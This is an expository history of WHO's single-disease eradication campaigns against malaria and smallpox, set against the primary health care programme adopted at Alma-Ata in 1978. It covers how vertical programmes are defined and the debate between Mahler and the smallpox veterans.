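# Vertical eradication campaigns versus primary health care after Alma-Ata

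## Smallpox, malaria and the conference at Alma-Ata

Since 1948 the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, has worked with two ideas of how to improve health in poor countries. One is to attack a single disease everywhere with a special campaign, and the other is to build permanent local health services that prevent and treat all kinds of illness, and to reduce the poverty behind much of it. In October 1977 WHO's smallpox campaign, an example of the first idea, traced the last natural case of the disease. In September 1978, at a conference in the Soviet city of Alma-Ata (now Almaty, in Kazakhstan), delegates of 134 governments adopted the second idea, called primary health care, as the way to reach "health for all" by the year 2000.

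Member governments set WHO's policy and budget at the annual World Health Assembly, and a Director-General heads the staff in Geneva. WHO can advise, train and send supplies, but it cannot compel governments to act. National budgets and foreign donors have provided most of the money for its large campaigns. UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, helped pay for the malaria campaign, supplied equipment to makers of smallpox vaccine, and co-hosted the conference at Alma-Ata.

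Public health specialists distinguish three degrees of success against a disease. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* gives the definitions that specialists agreed at a 1997 workshop. Control means holding a disease, such as diarrhoeal disease, at a locally acceptable level through continuous effort. Elimination means reducing new cases to zero in one country or region. Preventive measures must continue there because the infection can return, so a country that has eliminated measles still has to vaccinate its children. Eradication means permanently reducing new cases to zero worldwide, after which preventive measures can stop, as with smallpox. Older documents use "eradication" more loosely. A country that "eradicated" malaria in the 1960s had, in present terms, eliminated it, as Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso (2011) note in *Some Lessons for the Future from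 the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)*.

### The malaria campaign

Malaria was the first disease that WHO tried to eradicate. Most of the mosquito species that carry the parasite rest on a nearby surface after feeding. DDT, an insecticide that came into use in the 1940s, stays poisonous on a wall for months, so spraying each house once or twice a year could kill the mosquitoes before they passed the infection on. In one early success, the median death rate from malaria in the Venezuelan states with reliable death records fell from 173 per 100,000 people in 1941–1945 to 2 per 100,000 in 1949. These figures come from *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme*, a chapter of the 1988 official history of smallpox by Frank Fenner, D. A. Henderson and three colleagues. Henderson had directed the smallpox programme, so the history is well informed about the malaria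 campaign but written from a rival programme's perspective.

In 1951 mosquitoes in Greece began to survive DDT. Supporters of eradication argued that the world should therefore finish off malaria quickly, before its best weapon stopped working. The most forceful of them was Fred Soper, an American who had cleared an imported African malaria mosquito from Brazil and now headed the regional health office for the Americas. Wilbur Downs, a malaria researcher in Mexico, later recalled that when he told a meeting there that DDT broke down quickly in the clay of adobe walls, Soper took him by the neck and shook him. Downs's superiors ended his project soon afterwards.

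The World Health Assembly adopted malaria eradication as a goal in 1955, and international money then went only to countries that accepted both the goal and the prescribed method. By 1958, 63 countries had joined. Donors and governments spent an estimated $1.4 billion on the campaign between 1957 and 1967. From 1959 to 1966, malaria received 27 per cent of all funds that passed through WHO, while smallpox, which the Assembly had also resolved to eradicate, received 0.6 per cent.

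WHO's plan divided each national campaign into four phases. In the preparatory phase, staff mapped and numbered the houses and recruited and trained the workers. In the attack phase, which lasted three to five years, teams sprayed the inside walls of every building twice a year. Towards the end of this phase, agents began to visit each house every month and take blood from anyone who had had a fever. Once the malaria rate fell below one case per 1,000 people, routine spraying stopped and the consolidation phase began. The agents kept up their visits, treated the remaining cases and arranged for spraying wherever infection persisted. After three years without transmission, a country entered the maintenance phase. The planners expected countries to reach this phase within six to ten years of starting. The ordinary health services took over surveillance only at this point.

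The malaria campaign left out most of Africa south of the Sahara, where the disease killed the most people. In many areas there the mosquitoes breed all year round, and no national programme had yet succeeded. *Re-imagining the control of malaria in tropical Africa during the early years* (Litsios, 2015) quotes WHO's regional director for Africa, who spoke in January 1957 of the "temporary exclusion" of his region. In the early 1960s WHO started what it called pre-eradication programmes, mainly for Africa, to build up the health services that a campaign would need. According to Nájera and colleagues, nobody had a model of the minimum service required, and governments kept building clinics for their own political and financial reasons.

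Elsewhere, the campaigns were weakest in their final stages. Spraying needed a large, disciplined workforce and very little from clinics, but finding the last cases and noticing new ones needed people in every rural district who would recognise malaria and report it. WHO's malaria committee had assumed in its sixth report that official or unofficial health services would help with this. Much of Asia had few such services, as the historian Sunil Amrith observes in a passage reproduced in *Back to basics*, a history of "health for all" from Gavi, the international vaccine alliance. The committee also set stricter limits for ending spraying, first 0.5 and then 0.1 cases per 1,000 people a year, and told managers to weigh the capacity of local services as well. But managers treated meeting the limit as sufficient and moved on to the next phase.

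Most countries ran the malaria eradication campaign through a separate malaria service, which answered to a national council and the head of state and bypassed the health ministry. The service paid better than the clinics did, and in some countries it employed more people than all other government health programmes together. Henderson, who was not opposed to eradication, writes in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013) that the service hired some of the best people, with "substantial negative repercussions" for general health services. He was well placed to judge, but he gives no count of the staff the clinics lost or of the care patients went without.

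Progress looked good until about 1966. By then 59 per cent of the people in malarious areas lived where the campaign had reached the consolidation or maintenance phase, up from 26 per cent in 1959. But when WHO's committee reviewed 42 national programmes in that period, it found satisfactory progress in only 12. More and more areas went back from the consolidation phase to the attack phase. Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), which malariologists had visited as a model, suffered a large epidemic in 1968–1969, after its surveillance system had failed to react to four years of worsening figures. Funding was also short because the United States, which had supplied more than 85 per cent of WHO's special malaria fund, had stopped contributing to it in 1963. In 1969 the Assembly accepted that many countries would have to settle for control. Eradication remained the final goal, but UNICEF and the US Agency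 for International Development withdrew their support between 1970 and 1973, and severe epidemics followed in the Indian subcontinent and Turkey in the mid-1970s.

*The Global Health System* credits the campaign with considerable success in 25 countries, mostly islands and relatively rich countries, with a few poor ones that had good health services and seasonal malaria. Supporters of general health services read that list as proof that a campaign has lasting success only where clinics already exist. Nájera and colleagues lean the same way, and suggest that elimination may first require a long period of control that establishes a rural health service. They also point out that none of the countries WHO certified as free of malaria had been highly malarious to begin with. Good services tended to exist where malaria was easier to control, so the list cannot show how much each contributed. Other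 problems also limited the campaign. Mosquitoes became resistant to DDT in some places and avoided sprayed walls in others, the parasite became resistant to the main drug, and the campaign had neglected research because its planners believed they already had the tools they needed.

The official history describes a belief within WHO and among its donors, which some held with "almost ideological fervour", that any programme with its own staff and a single target disease was a heresy. Such programmes were called "vertical". *Lessons and Benefits*, the closing chapter of the same history, reports that several aid agencies resolved never to pay for eradication again, and that some doubted whether they should fund single-disease programmes at all. Marcolino Candau, WHO's Director-General in the 1960s, did not believe any disease could be eradicated. Some malaria specialists blamed smallpox for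 drawing attention and money away from malaria in 1967. This claim has little support, since malaria still received about four times as much through WHO as smallpox did between 1967 and 1970, and most of the malaria programmes under review were already in trouble.

### Smallpox

Smallpox eradication therefore went forward in a hostile climate. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed it in 1958, and the Assembly agreed unanimously in 1959 but gave the programme almost no money. In 1966 the Assembly approved, by two votes, a plan to spend $2.4 million a year from WHO's budget. The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme began on 1 January 1967 under Henderson, an American epidemiologist who had run disease surveillance at what is now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Smallpox was then endemic in 31 countries or territories, infecting 10 to 15 million people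 a year and killing 1.5 to 2 million of them. The programme combined mass vaccination with surveillance and containment, which meant finding each outbreak quickly and vaccinating the people around it. Unlike the malaria campaign, it worked through national health services and let each country adapt the method. Western and central Africa, among the poorest and worst affected regions, were free of the disease by 1970. India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nepal followed by 1975, after vast house-to-house searches. The last natural case occurred in Merka, Somalia, on 26 October 1977. Independent commissions then examined the evidence country by country, and in May 1980 the World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated.

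### The conference

While Henderson's teams were closing in on the last smallpox cases, WHO's leadership was turning toward basic health services. Halfdan Mahler, a Danish physician who was Director-General from 1973 to 1988, had spent most of the 1950s in India as a WHO officer with the national tuberculosis programme. He was a preacher's son who called social justice a "holy word". His arrival sped up a change that had already begun. Cueto (2004), in a history of the origins of primary health care, counts 85 WHO projects on basic health services in 1965 and 156 in 1971.

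Nájera and colleagues rank the failure to eradicate malaria among the main stimuli for the primary health care movement. Cueto gives as much weight to medical missionaries who trained village workers, to China's "barefoot doctors" (villagers with brief medical training who served their own communities), and to the newly independent states, which wanted to direct their own development. WHO might well have turned towards general services even if malaria had gone better, though the campaign's collapse gave critics a vivid example. In 1975 WHO and UNICEF published a joint report on alternatives to the single-disease approach, and a year later Mahler proposed "Health for All by the Year 2000" as the goal.

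Cold War rivalry influenced where the conference was held. China's delegates had first suggested the meeting. The Soviet Union opposed it at first, but as the idea gained support it offered $2 million on condition that the delegates met on Soviet soil. WHO asked for a city other than Moscow. China did not attend. Mahler had wanted more time to prepare, as he told the Bulletin of the World Health Organization in *Primary health care comes full circle* (2008), but the Executive Board, which oversees WHO between Assemblies, overruled him.

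About 3,000 delegates from 134 governments and 67 international organisations met at Alma-Ata from 6 to 12 September 1978. The organisers had hoped for planners and education specialists who could carry health policy into other ministries, but few came, and most of the delegates worked for health ministries. By Mahler's account, there was "a lot of fighting" before and during the meeting, and the mention of family planning nearly prevented agreement on the text. The delegates approved the Declaration of Alma-Ata by acclamation. It called for basic care for everyone, community participation in running that care, and action on the social causes of illness. The World Health Assembly endorsed it in 1979.

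Henry Labouisse led UNICEF at the time of the conference. His successor, James Grant, ran the agency through the 1980s and made the survival of young children its main priority. Grant had no part in the decisions of 1978, but he strongly influenced what happened to them. He was also among the leading backers of the 1988 decision to eradicate polio.

By May 1980, the same Assembly had endorsed primary health care as the key to health for all and celebrated the end of smallpox. Each side in WHO could point to a recent lesson. Veterans of smallpox had seen a precise target attract money, staff and political attention that general health services had seldom received. Mahler and his allies had seen malaria return to countries where spraying had stopped and nobody was left to detect new cases. Even the smallpox history included a warning that the programme could not serve as a template, because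 smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate. No animal carried it, its rash was unmistakable, and a single vaccination gave long protection. Governments and donors had limited money for health in poor countries and had to decide which of the two approaches should be the model to follow.

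## What makes a health programme vertical

Critics of the malaria campaign used "vertical" as a reproach, but by 1965 the word also had a neutral definition. In a paper that WHO published that year, C. L. Gonzalez called an approach vertical if it tried to solve one health problem through "single-purpose machinery". A horizontal approach tackled health problems together, over the long term, through permanent general health services. Reviewing the paper forty years later in *Mass campaigns versus general health services*, the health economist Anne Mills (2005) adds that in a vertical programme a specialised service with its own health workers directs, supervises and carries out the work, wholly or to a great extent. However, one agency can direct a programme while another carries it out.

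Gonzalez thought that countries needed permanent services in the long run but that measures against particular diseases could improve health sooner. Planners should therefore coordinate the two and work towards a single scheme of general services. He suggested judging a proposed campaign by the importance of the disease, its effect on the economy, the wishes of the population, the tools available and whether the administration could cope. He also proposed turning single-purpose staff into general health workers once a campaign had achieved its aim. Such handovers could be slow. Nepal began merging malaria control and other disease programmes into its general services in six districts in 1974, but did not do so on a large scale until 1988. Mills judged that by 2005 many low-income countries were no nearer to the strong general services that Gonzalez had wanted.

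### Four components

People who argue about vertical programmes often have different parts of a programme in mind. *When do vertical (stand-alone) programmes have a place in health systems?* (Atun, Bennett and Duran, 2008), a policy brief for European health ministers, separates four components: governance (who sets the goals and whom managers answer to), organisation (who runs the daily work), funding, and service delivery (treating or vaccinating people).

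A programme can have a separate budget, management or delivery without being separate in all three. In many countries immunisation has its own health ministry unit and donor funding, but ordinary clinics give the vaccines. Elsewhere immunisation shares a budget and management with other services, but a dedicated team vaccinates at a special weekly session. Tuberculosis clinics in many former Soviet republics are separate in all three. Atun and colleagues therefore describe a continuum, with WHO's polio eradication programme near the vertical end and comprehensive primary health care at the other. Routine immunisation lies between them.

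Mills lists smallpox eradication among her prime examples of a vertical programme, along with the yaws campaigns of the 1950s and the control of onchocerciasis (river blindness). Smallpox looks like a much less clear-cut example when each of the four components is considered separately. Most of the evidence comes from the insiders' account in *Lessons and Benefits*.

The smallpox programme had its own goal of zero cases, shared by everyone in it, but no separate chain of command. From 1974 managers also set targets for speed. Teams had to discover 75 per cent of outbreaks within two weeks of the first case and start containment within 48 hours of discovery, and no new case was to appear more than 17 days after that. But WHO could only persuade governments to meet these targets. Some national laboratory directors refused to submit their vaccine for testing, and the smallpox officers in their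 countries had no power to make them. WHO's own six regional offices were also largely autonomous.

The smallpox programme was most vertical in its organisation, at least in Geneva. Between 1959 and 1966, WHO had at most one medical officer at headquarters and four or five in the field working specifically on smallpox. The number of smallpox staff rose to about 50 in 1967 and eventually to more than 100. A special unit in Geneva gradually took over vaccine testing, case reports and smallpox research from other departments. WHO also asked every country to put one named person in charge, but national offices often remained tiny. One of the largest countries had a single professional in its smallpox directorate until 1972. Governments readily added hundreds of vaccinators but resisted appointing a few more senior supervisors.

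The programme had earmarked money both from WHO's regular budget, which provided $2.4 million a year, and from funds that most of the affected countries set aside. These countries paid an estimated two-thirds of the total, though few had to spend much more than they already spent on smallpox control. WHO's contribution was small but unusually flexible. In western and central Africa, for example, the United States paid for almost everything except petrol, vehicle repairs and travel allowances, which its rules did not let it cover. WHO paid for these, and the teams could not have worked without them. It also advanced cash to its field advisers and senior national staff so that they could act without waiting for a ministry to release funds.

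The smallpox programme used both special teams and general health services. WHO's staff were few beside the tens of thousands of national workers, most of whom had already worked on smallpox control or came from other health programmes. The national workers received a week or two of practical training. Special teams did much of the vaccinating, partly because a manager could supervise 10 to 25 teams more easily than 100 to 250 health centres. The programme depended on ordinary clinics for case reports, and smallpox staff trained and visited those clinics. In every country, some general health workers also took part in vaccination and searches because the full-time staff could not do all the work.

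### Was smallpox separately administered?

Henderson and his co-authors conclude that the programme was "far from being separately or autonomously administered". This fairly describes who gave the orders and who did most of the work, but it fits the money and the Geneva unit less well. They also argue at length in the same chapter that a special programme was essential, since few health centres vaccinated anyone, many kept vaccine too long after opening it, and hospitals often spread smallpox among their own patients. Performance improved significantly, they write, only when smallpox staff trained and regularly supervised the clinics. So the programme used the general services but did not leave them to manage alone.

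Historians using WHO's archives also object that the official account describes good ideas handed down from the top and neglects what governments achieved before 1967. Bhattacharya and Campani (2020) make this argument in *Re-assessing the Foundations*. They show that WHO's Director-General had already proposed in 1959 that each country run its own campaign and integrate it into its general health services. Burma (now Myanmar) did much of this and was free of smallpox by 1966, which they attribute partly to its good rural health services.

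Other governments limited WHO's influence in different ways. Argentina signed an agreement in 1967 to join the intensified programme, but insisted on using its own liquid vaccine, which was cheaper than the freeze-dried vaccine WHO wanted. Brazil's states ran the country's first national campaign, which began in 1962. The military government that seized power in 1964 moved control to the capital, and in 1967 it admitted only three medical officers and a statistician from the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which also serves as WHO's office for the Americas. Brazil's second campaign was therefore more vertical than its first, although WHO had very little say in it.

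The two accounts differ less about command than their tone suggests. Bhattacharya and Campani find that top-down imposition "remained impossible", and *Lessons and Benefits* concedes that no two national programmes were exactly alike. They disagree mainly about who deserves the credit. The variety among programmes matters more for anyone who wants to learn from smallpox, because a result from one country may not hold for a programme organised quite differently in another. Bhattacharya (2008), in *The local bases of global public health*, complains that both sides of the debate have argued from ideal models and paid little attention to what happened locally. He recommends "adaptive verticality", meaning single-target programmes that managers adjust to each place in partnership with local people.

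### Eradication and control

Arguments about vertical programmes also tend to run together with arguments about eradication. Eradication is a goal, and a government can pursue it, or control, through separate or general services. Real programmes fill all four combinations:

| | Eradication | Control |
|---|---|---|
| **Mainly vertical** | WHO's malaria campaign, 1955–1969 | Tuberculosis clinics in former Soviet republics |
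| **Mainly horizontal** | Paraguay's share of smallpox eradication, 1967–1972 | Schistosomiasis control in Saudi Arabia |

The two programmes in the right-hand column both aimed at control, but they treated patients in very different settings. Saudi Arabia brought its work against schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, into primary health care and controlled the epidemic, according to research that Atun and colleagues cite. In many countries of eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, a drug user with both HIV and tuberculosis may have to attend a separate institute for each condition. That is a serious objection to separate clinics with no planned end, but a much weaker one to a campaign that vaccinates each person once and then closes.

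Horizontal eradication is the hardest combination to find. Paraguay had agreed with PAHO to run a national vaccination campaign but could not afford one, so its health centres went on vaccinating. *South America*, a chapter in the official smallpox history, reports that a team from WHO and Paraguay found no smallpox in 1971, and that 78.5 per cent of the people it examined had vaccination scars. Even Paraguay is not a pure case, because a mass campaign in 1958–1960 had reportedly reached 86 per cent of the population, and Bhattacharya and Campani mention another after smallpox came in from Brazil in 1964 and 1965.

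Neither of WHO's worldwide campaigns would fit entirely in that cell. General services can get rid of a disease within their own country, but eradication also requires someone to compare countries and move vaccine, money and experienced staff to wherever the disease persists. Health centres in one country cannot do that for another, so an eradication programme probably needs a vertical element at the international level even if every national programme is horizontal.

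### Countries that ended smallpox by routine vaccination

Uruguay is a harder test for supporters of special campaigns. Its government began to administer smallpox vaccination in 1836, six years after independence. *Small(pox) success?*, Birn's critical essay for the thirtieth anniversary of eradication, reports that two-thirds of the population had been vaccinated by 1908, and almost 90 per cent in the capital. In 1910 a senior health official caught smallpox on a rural inspection and died. The government then made vaccination compulsory and revaccinated much of the population.

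By 1959 smallpox no longer circulated in Uruguay. The country reported 40 cases in the 1960s, all known or believed to be imported. It found and documented them promptly, which few of its neighbours did. Between 1967 and 1971, staff of the ordinary health facilities gave 1.3 million vaccinations in a country of 2.8 million people, and special campaigns gave another 650,000. PAHO had signed an agreement with Uruguay by then, and international support came to about $49,000 over those five years. The official history records no such spending there between 1953 and 1966, so international eradication funds can hardly explain why Uruguay was already free of smallpox.

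Birn concludes that smallpox could be ended either by a targeted campaign or by vaccination as part of a growing welfare state, "with targeted campaigns as needed". She argues that it was still killing people in the 1960s because poor countries with weak health systems had been unable to make enough use of a vaccine that already worked. This is a strong argument that the worldwide programme was not the only way to end smallpox, but it is weaker as advice for the countries that still had the disease in 1967. Those countries had no services comparable to Uruguay's, and Uruguay had been vaccinating for well over a century by then, whereas the worldwide programme took less than eleven years.

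Uruguay had eliminated smallpox, but its vaccinators could not stop because Brazil, across the border, reported 7,407 cases in 1969. The Soviet Union had faced the same problem since the 1930s, when it ended smallpox at home by compulsory vaccination but kept receiving cases from its neighbours. Its delegates used this experience in 1958 to argue for a worldwide programme.

Peru, where routine services were weaker, shows that a country needed regular vaccination after a mass campaign to stay free of smallpox while a neighbour still had it. Peru ran a mass vaccination campaign with PAHO's help in the early 1950s and recorded no smallpox for several years after 1954. In 1963 the disease came back from Brazil and spread through the Amazon region into the Andes and as far as Lima, with 865 cases reported that year. Investigators blamed weak rural vaccination services, which had left groups of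 people without immunity. The government had to mount another mass campaign to stop the outbreak.

### Which choices are real

Each of the four components is a matter of degree, so a government does not have to choose between two pure types. It can earmark money and still deliver vaccines through clinics, or set up a special unit that answers to the health ministry like any other unit. It can also change these arrangements as its health services improve.

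Governments have to decide together whether to eradicate a disease or only control it, because no country can safely stop vaccinating until every other country has also reached zero cases. If they commit half-heartedly, they may pay for a campaign without getting its main benefit.

A government also has to decide whether a special programme will end. Atun and colleagues advise planners of temporary programmes to settle in advance how the general services will take over. Programmes that must last indefinitely need permanent links with those services, such as joint planning and pooled funds. Waiting makes a merger harder because staff acquire an interest in keeping their programme separate.

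A campaign can also draw scarce staff and money away from general services. If it attracts new money, as the smallpox veterans believed, it need not take any from clinics. Staff time is harder to increase. A nurse who spends the week searching villages for smallpox is not in the health centre, whichever department pays her. A programme with its own workforce takes people from general services when it hires them, while one that relies on clinic staff may take up their time repeatedly. In 1965, Gonzalez warned planners not to overburden front-line workers with campaign work.

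## Alma-Ata's programme and the case against further eradication campaigns

In 1965 Gonzalez advised planners to coordinate special campaigns with general health services and to merge the two over time. The delegates at Alma-Ata wanted to move faster, and in a recommendation attached to their declaration they asked governments to integrate single-purpose programmes into primary health care "as quickly and smoothly as possible". Two years later, after smallpox had been eradicated, Halfdan Mahler argued that WHO should not try to eradicate other diseases in the same way. The leaders of the smallpox programme defended special programmes in print, but they accepted more of his argument than their tone suggests.

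### What the delegates asked for

WHO's *Declaration of Alma-Ata* (1978) has ten short articles. In the first three, the delegates declared health a fundamental human right and condemned inequality in health between and within countries. They also linked better health to a New International Economic Order, the UN General Assembly's 1974 plan for helping poorer countries develop.

Article VI defines primary health care as essential care that everyone in a community can reach, using scientifically sound and socially acceptable methods, at a cost the community and country can afford to sustain. It is people's first contact with the health system, close to where they live and work. Article VII lists the minimum content: teaching people about local health problems, enough nourishing food, clean water and sanitation, care for mothers and children (with family planning), vaccination against the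 main infections, control of diseases endemic to the area, treatment of everyday illnesses and injuries, and essential drugs. Drug spending helps to explain the last item. *Report on International Conference on Primary Health Care* (Tcheknavorian-Asenbauer, 1978) states that developing countries spent almost half of their health money on drugs, nearly three times the share in many developed countries. Tcheknavorian-Asenbauer attended for the UN Industrial Development Organization, which wanted to help poor countries make their own medicines.

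Two of the eight elements, immunisation and the control of endemic diseases, target particular illnesses. The delegates thus accepted vaccines but objected to separate programmes for delivering them.

Much of the rest of the declaration concerns matters outside medicine. The delegates wanted agriculture, industry, education, housing, public works and communications to coordinate their contributions to health. They gave people "the right and duty to participate individually and collectively" in planning and carrying out their own care, a much larger role than receiving a vaccination. Their target was for everyone in the world to be healthy enough by the year 2000 to lead a socially and economically productive life.

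Mahler and Henry Labouisse, the head of UNICEF, explained the reasoning in a joint report to the conference, reprinted in WHO's *Primary Health Care* (1978). They estimated that probably four-fifths of the world's population had no access to any permanent form of health care, though the delegates said more cautiously that more than half lacked "proper" care. Most countries spent their health money mainly on sophisticated city hospitals, which the two men believed did not improve the health of even the few who used them. Under the new policy, community health workers would provide most basic care, living among the people they served and, in many societies, chosen by them. Clinics and hospitals would train and supply these workers and take the patients they could not treat.

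The two men expected opposition. Doctors and political pressure groups might resist a fairer distribution of money, and medical manufacturers might resist simpler technology. They suggested that governments could win over the manufacturers by pointing to the large untapped market for cheap equipment. They also worried about supporters who would mistake primary health care for the cheapest possible medicine for the poor. They thought it required a growing health budget, with a larger share for the people who had least, and more generous help from rich countries.

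Nobody had secured the money for primary health care. In the declaration, the delegates proposed finding part of it through disarmament. Cueto points out that WHO had no significant funds for training village workers or building health centres. He also cites a 1986 study of cost estimates, which concluded that their wide range showed "how little is known about this area".

### Where the programme came from

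Cueto finds three main ideas in the declaration. One is appropriate technology, meaning methods that are scientifically sound, affordable and relevant to most people's illnesses. Its advocates criticized body scanners, heart-lung machines and the urban hospitals that absorbed scarce money and staff for the benefit of a minority. Mahler compared medical technology to the magic of the sorcerer's apprentice, which escapes his control.

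The delegates also opposed medical elitism. They disliked both the overspecialised training of doctors in poor countries and health campaigns designed at the top and carried down to villages. They wanted to train lay people and to work with midwives and traditional healers. Tcheknavorian-Asenbauer thought the main result of the conference was that responsibility for health care had moved away from doctors alone and towards the community.

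The third idea was that health is a tool for social and economic development as well as a result of it. Healthier people can work and learn more, and a richer society can pay for better care. In their joint report, Mahler and Labouisse gave the example that controlling malaria, sleeping sickness or river blindness could open new land to settlers. They added that the gains would last only if somebody kept looking after the settlers' health.

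These ideas had several sources. China's barefoot doctors showed that villagers with brief training could provide care on a very large scale. They put prevention ahead of cure and combined Western with traditional medicine, and they became famous abroad at about the time China entered the UN system. The Christian Medical Commission, which medical missionaries had set up in the late 1960s, promoted village workers equipped with essential drugs and simple methods. Its journal, *Contact*, was probably the first publication to use the term "primary health care". Fifty WHO staff received the journal, and the commission's parent body had its main office near WHO's headquarters in Geneva. The commission and WHO began to work together formally in 1974. One member of the commission, the physician John Bryant, had already written in 1969 that the most serious health needs "cannot be met by teams with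 spray guns and vaccinating syringes", almost certainly referring to the campaigns against malaria and smallpox.

The most direct source of Alma-Ata's programme was the 1975 report by WHO and UNICEF, *Alternative Approaches to Meeting Basic Health Needs in Developing Countries*. The report attributed most illness in these countries to malnutrition and to diarrhoeal, respiratory and vector-borne diseases (those that insects and other animals carry), which it described as "the results of poverty, squalor and ignorance". It then examined why primary health care had succeeded in nine countries, including China, Cuba, Tanzania and Venezuela. These cases were useful evidence that general services could work in poor countries. But because the report covered only successes, it could not establish how often such services failed or whether the same methods would work under a less committed government.

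### Mahler's argument of 1980

Mahler announced in Nairobi on 26 October 1979 that smallpox was gone. In his report on WHO's work in 1978 and 1979, he praised the smallpox eradication programme's staff and research and called it a "cost/benefit success story if there ever was one". But he also wrote in the report, which Birn quotes at length, that the important lessons to be learned from smallpox did not include singling out other diseases for worldwide eradication, an idea he called "tempting but illusory".

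The case against further campaigns has three premises, and in this passage Mahler stated only the biological one. He argued that smallpox passed only from person to person and that its epidemiology was "unlike that of any other disease", so success against it was a poor guide to what WHO could do elsewhere. As he stated it, the premise is too broad, because measles and polio also depend on humans to keep circulating. Smallpox was unusual in its combination of features, several of which measles and polio lack.

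The next premise, from the 1975 report and the declaration, is that most illness in poor countries results from poverty. If so, a campaign that removes one disease leaves people exposed to all the others, and only general services and social change will make them much healthier. Mahler clearly believed this, praising Alma-Ata for its "demand for social justice in health matters" and finding in it "clear indications" of the way forward.

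The remaining premise is that campaigns distract governments and donors from that broader work. Birn infers this from Mahler's report, in which he describes smallpox eradication as the triumph of one aspiration and Alma-Ata as the beginning of a greater one. The inference is plausible, but Mahler did not state the premise there.

He supported some work on particular diseases. According to *The past, present, and future of immunization in the Americas*, in 1977 he put $1 million from WHO's regular budget into its Expanded Programme on Immunization, which aimed to give children several vaccines routinely. He objected to worldwide campaigns to reduce a disease to zero cases, a narrower position than the one his critics often attacked.

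### What the eradicators conceded

Henderson, the former director of the smallpox programme, wrote in *Smallpox Eradication* (1980) that he could see no other disease with the right combination of severity, suitable epidemiology and affordable technology for eradication. He advised people to "eradicate for now the word 'eradication'". The smallpox programme, he wrote, had stretched its staff and money "to and often beyond conceivable limits" and succeeded "by only the narrowest of margins", helped repeatedly by lucky political and natural events. He added that the malaria eradication campaign had prevented countries from developing effective malaria control.

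In 1988 Henderson and his co-authors repeated in *Lessons and Benefits* that the smallpox programme could not serve as a template. They added that smallpox was also an easy target because it had no long-term carriers and people infected without symptoms did not pass it on. An earlier campaign against yaws, a disfiguring skin disease that penicillin cures, shows how much symptomless infection mattered. Health workers examined some 160 million people in 46 countries and treated 50 million, but nobody carried out surveillance for the first ten years. When researchers eventually tested blood samples, they found far more symptomless infections than anyone had suspected, which made eradication impossible. In *Eradication*, written some 17 years after the end of smallpox, Henderson also blamed WHO for starting the yaws and malaria campaigns without large pilot projects in difficult areas.

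Within a month of the World Health Assembly declaring smallpox eradicated in May 1980, the Fogarty International Center in the United States convened a meeting on which disease to eradicate next. Henderson and Frank Fenner, who opened the meeting, told participants that no disease was a suitable candidate for worldwide eradication. Participants nevertheless proposed targets ranging from urban rabies to leprosy and gum disease, and after a tumultuous discussion they settled on measles, polio and yaws as suitable for at least regional eradication. Henderson recalls that he was not invited to later conferences on the subject.

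Mahler's view may have delayed further eradication campaigns at WHO. The Assembly did not vote for another worldwide campaign until May 1988, when it chose to eradicate polio, two months before his retirement took effect. Birn reports that even then his closest adviser, Joshua Cohen, recommended the word "eliminated" instead of "eradicated". Henderson remained sceptical for decades and endorsed the polio campaign only in 2011, according to the historian Nancy Stepan in Rorotoko's *On the continued appeal of disease eradication* (2011). Stepan thinks such campaigns should be "exceptional and rare".

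### Could general services reach everyone?

Henderson objected to what Mahler wanted to put in place of campaigns. He said that primary health care meant "all things to all people", and that the word "horizontal", applied to the programmes he had seen, would "best describe the sleeping postures of the workers". In 1980 he wrote that he had "no idea" what health for all by the year 2000 meant and knew nobody who expected to achieve it.

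Henderson and his co-authors developed the serious argument behind the joke in *Lessons and Benefits*. Doctors and administrators had designed clinics and hospitals to treat people who come for help. Only part of the population does so, usually the better educated, and the doctors in charge of health centres rarely left the building to find the rest. Clinic staff also judge their work by their skill, the quality of their equipment and the number of patients they treat. The staff of a preventive programme have to know how many people in the district are still unprotected or ill, including those who have never visited a clinic. They must therefore be able to persuade the public, choose convenient times and places, and measure how much disease remains. Henderson and his colleagues concluded that few existing health services could do both kinds of work, and that curative medicine had therefore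 remained dominant.

This description of the clinics is close to Mahler's own. He and Labouisse had also complained that medical care served a privileged few and that its providers had lost contact with their patients. But the smallpox veterans wanted trained specialists at every level of a programme to plan the work and teach clinic staff their part, whereas Mahler wanted to rebuild the whole service around village workers. The veterans had seen how clinics performed before anyone had tried to reform them along the lines of Alma-Ata, so we can learn little from their evidence about how reformed clinics would have done.

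Supporters of eradication had a stronger answer to the claim that disease in poor countries cannot be dealt with apart from poverty. Of the 21 countries in the western and central African programme, which included some of the poorest in the world, 17 were free of smallpox within two years of its start in January 1967. Their people were no richer by then, and their clinics were not much better. A government need not wait for development to tackle a disease that has a good vaccine. However, the 1975 report had listed malnutrition, diarrhoea and respiratory infections among the main causes of illness. No single vaccination would prevent those, and smallpox vaccination did not improve the water people drank.

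Both sides used China as an example. Supporters of primary health care admired its barefoot doctors. Henderson and his colleagues cited the economist Dean Jamison, who had attributed much of China's progress over 30 years to its four or five special health campaigns each year. The two explanations are compatible, since a campaign needs people in the villages to carry it out. China's record therefore cannot show whether campaigns or permanent services contributed more.

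### Money and supervision

The smallpox veterans replied to the charge that campaigns distract from general services by arguing that those services would not have received the money anyway. Programmes with a clear aim, usually within a set period, had attracted more support from politicians and the public than programmes with vaguer goals. *Lessons and Benefits* gives several reasons why prevention does badly in the ordinary competition for funds. A minister can point to a new hospital more easily than to an outbreak that did not happen. The doctors ministers consult are mostly clinicians, who want facilities they will use themselves. And the people who most need preventive services have the least political influence. A special programme could correct some of this bias against prevention.

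The best example offered was the Expanded Programme on Immunization. In 1977 the World Health Assembly set it the goal of providing six vaccines to children worldwide by 1990. UNICEF and other donors gave unprecedented sums, governments organised special programmes, and vaccination coverage rose significantly in many countries. This is good evidence that a clear target attracts support. It is weaker evidence for eradication, because the programme aimed at high coverage and had no point at which vaccination could stop.

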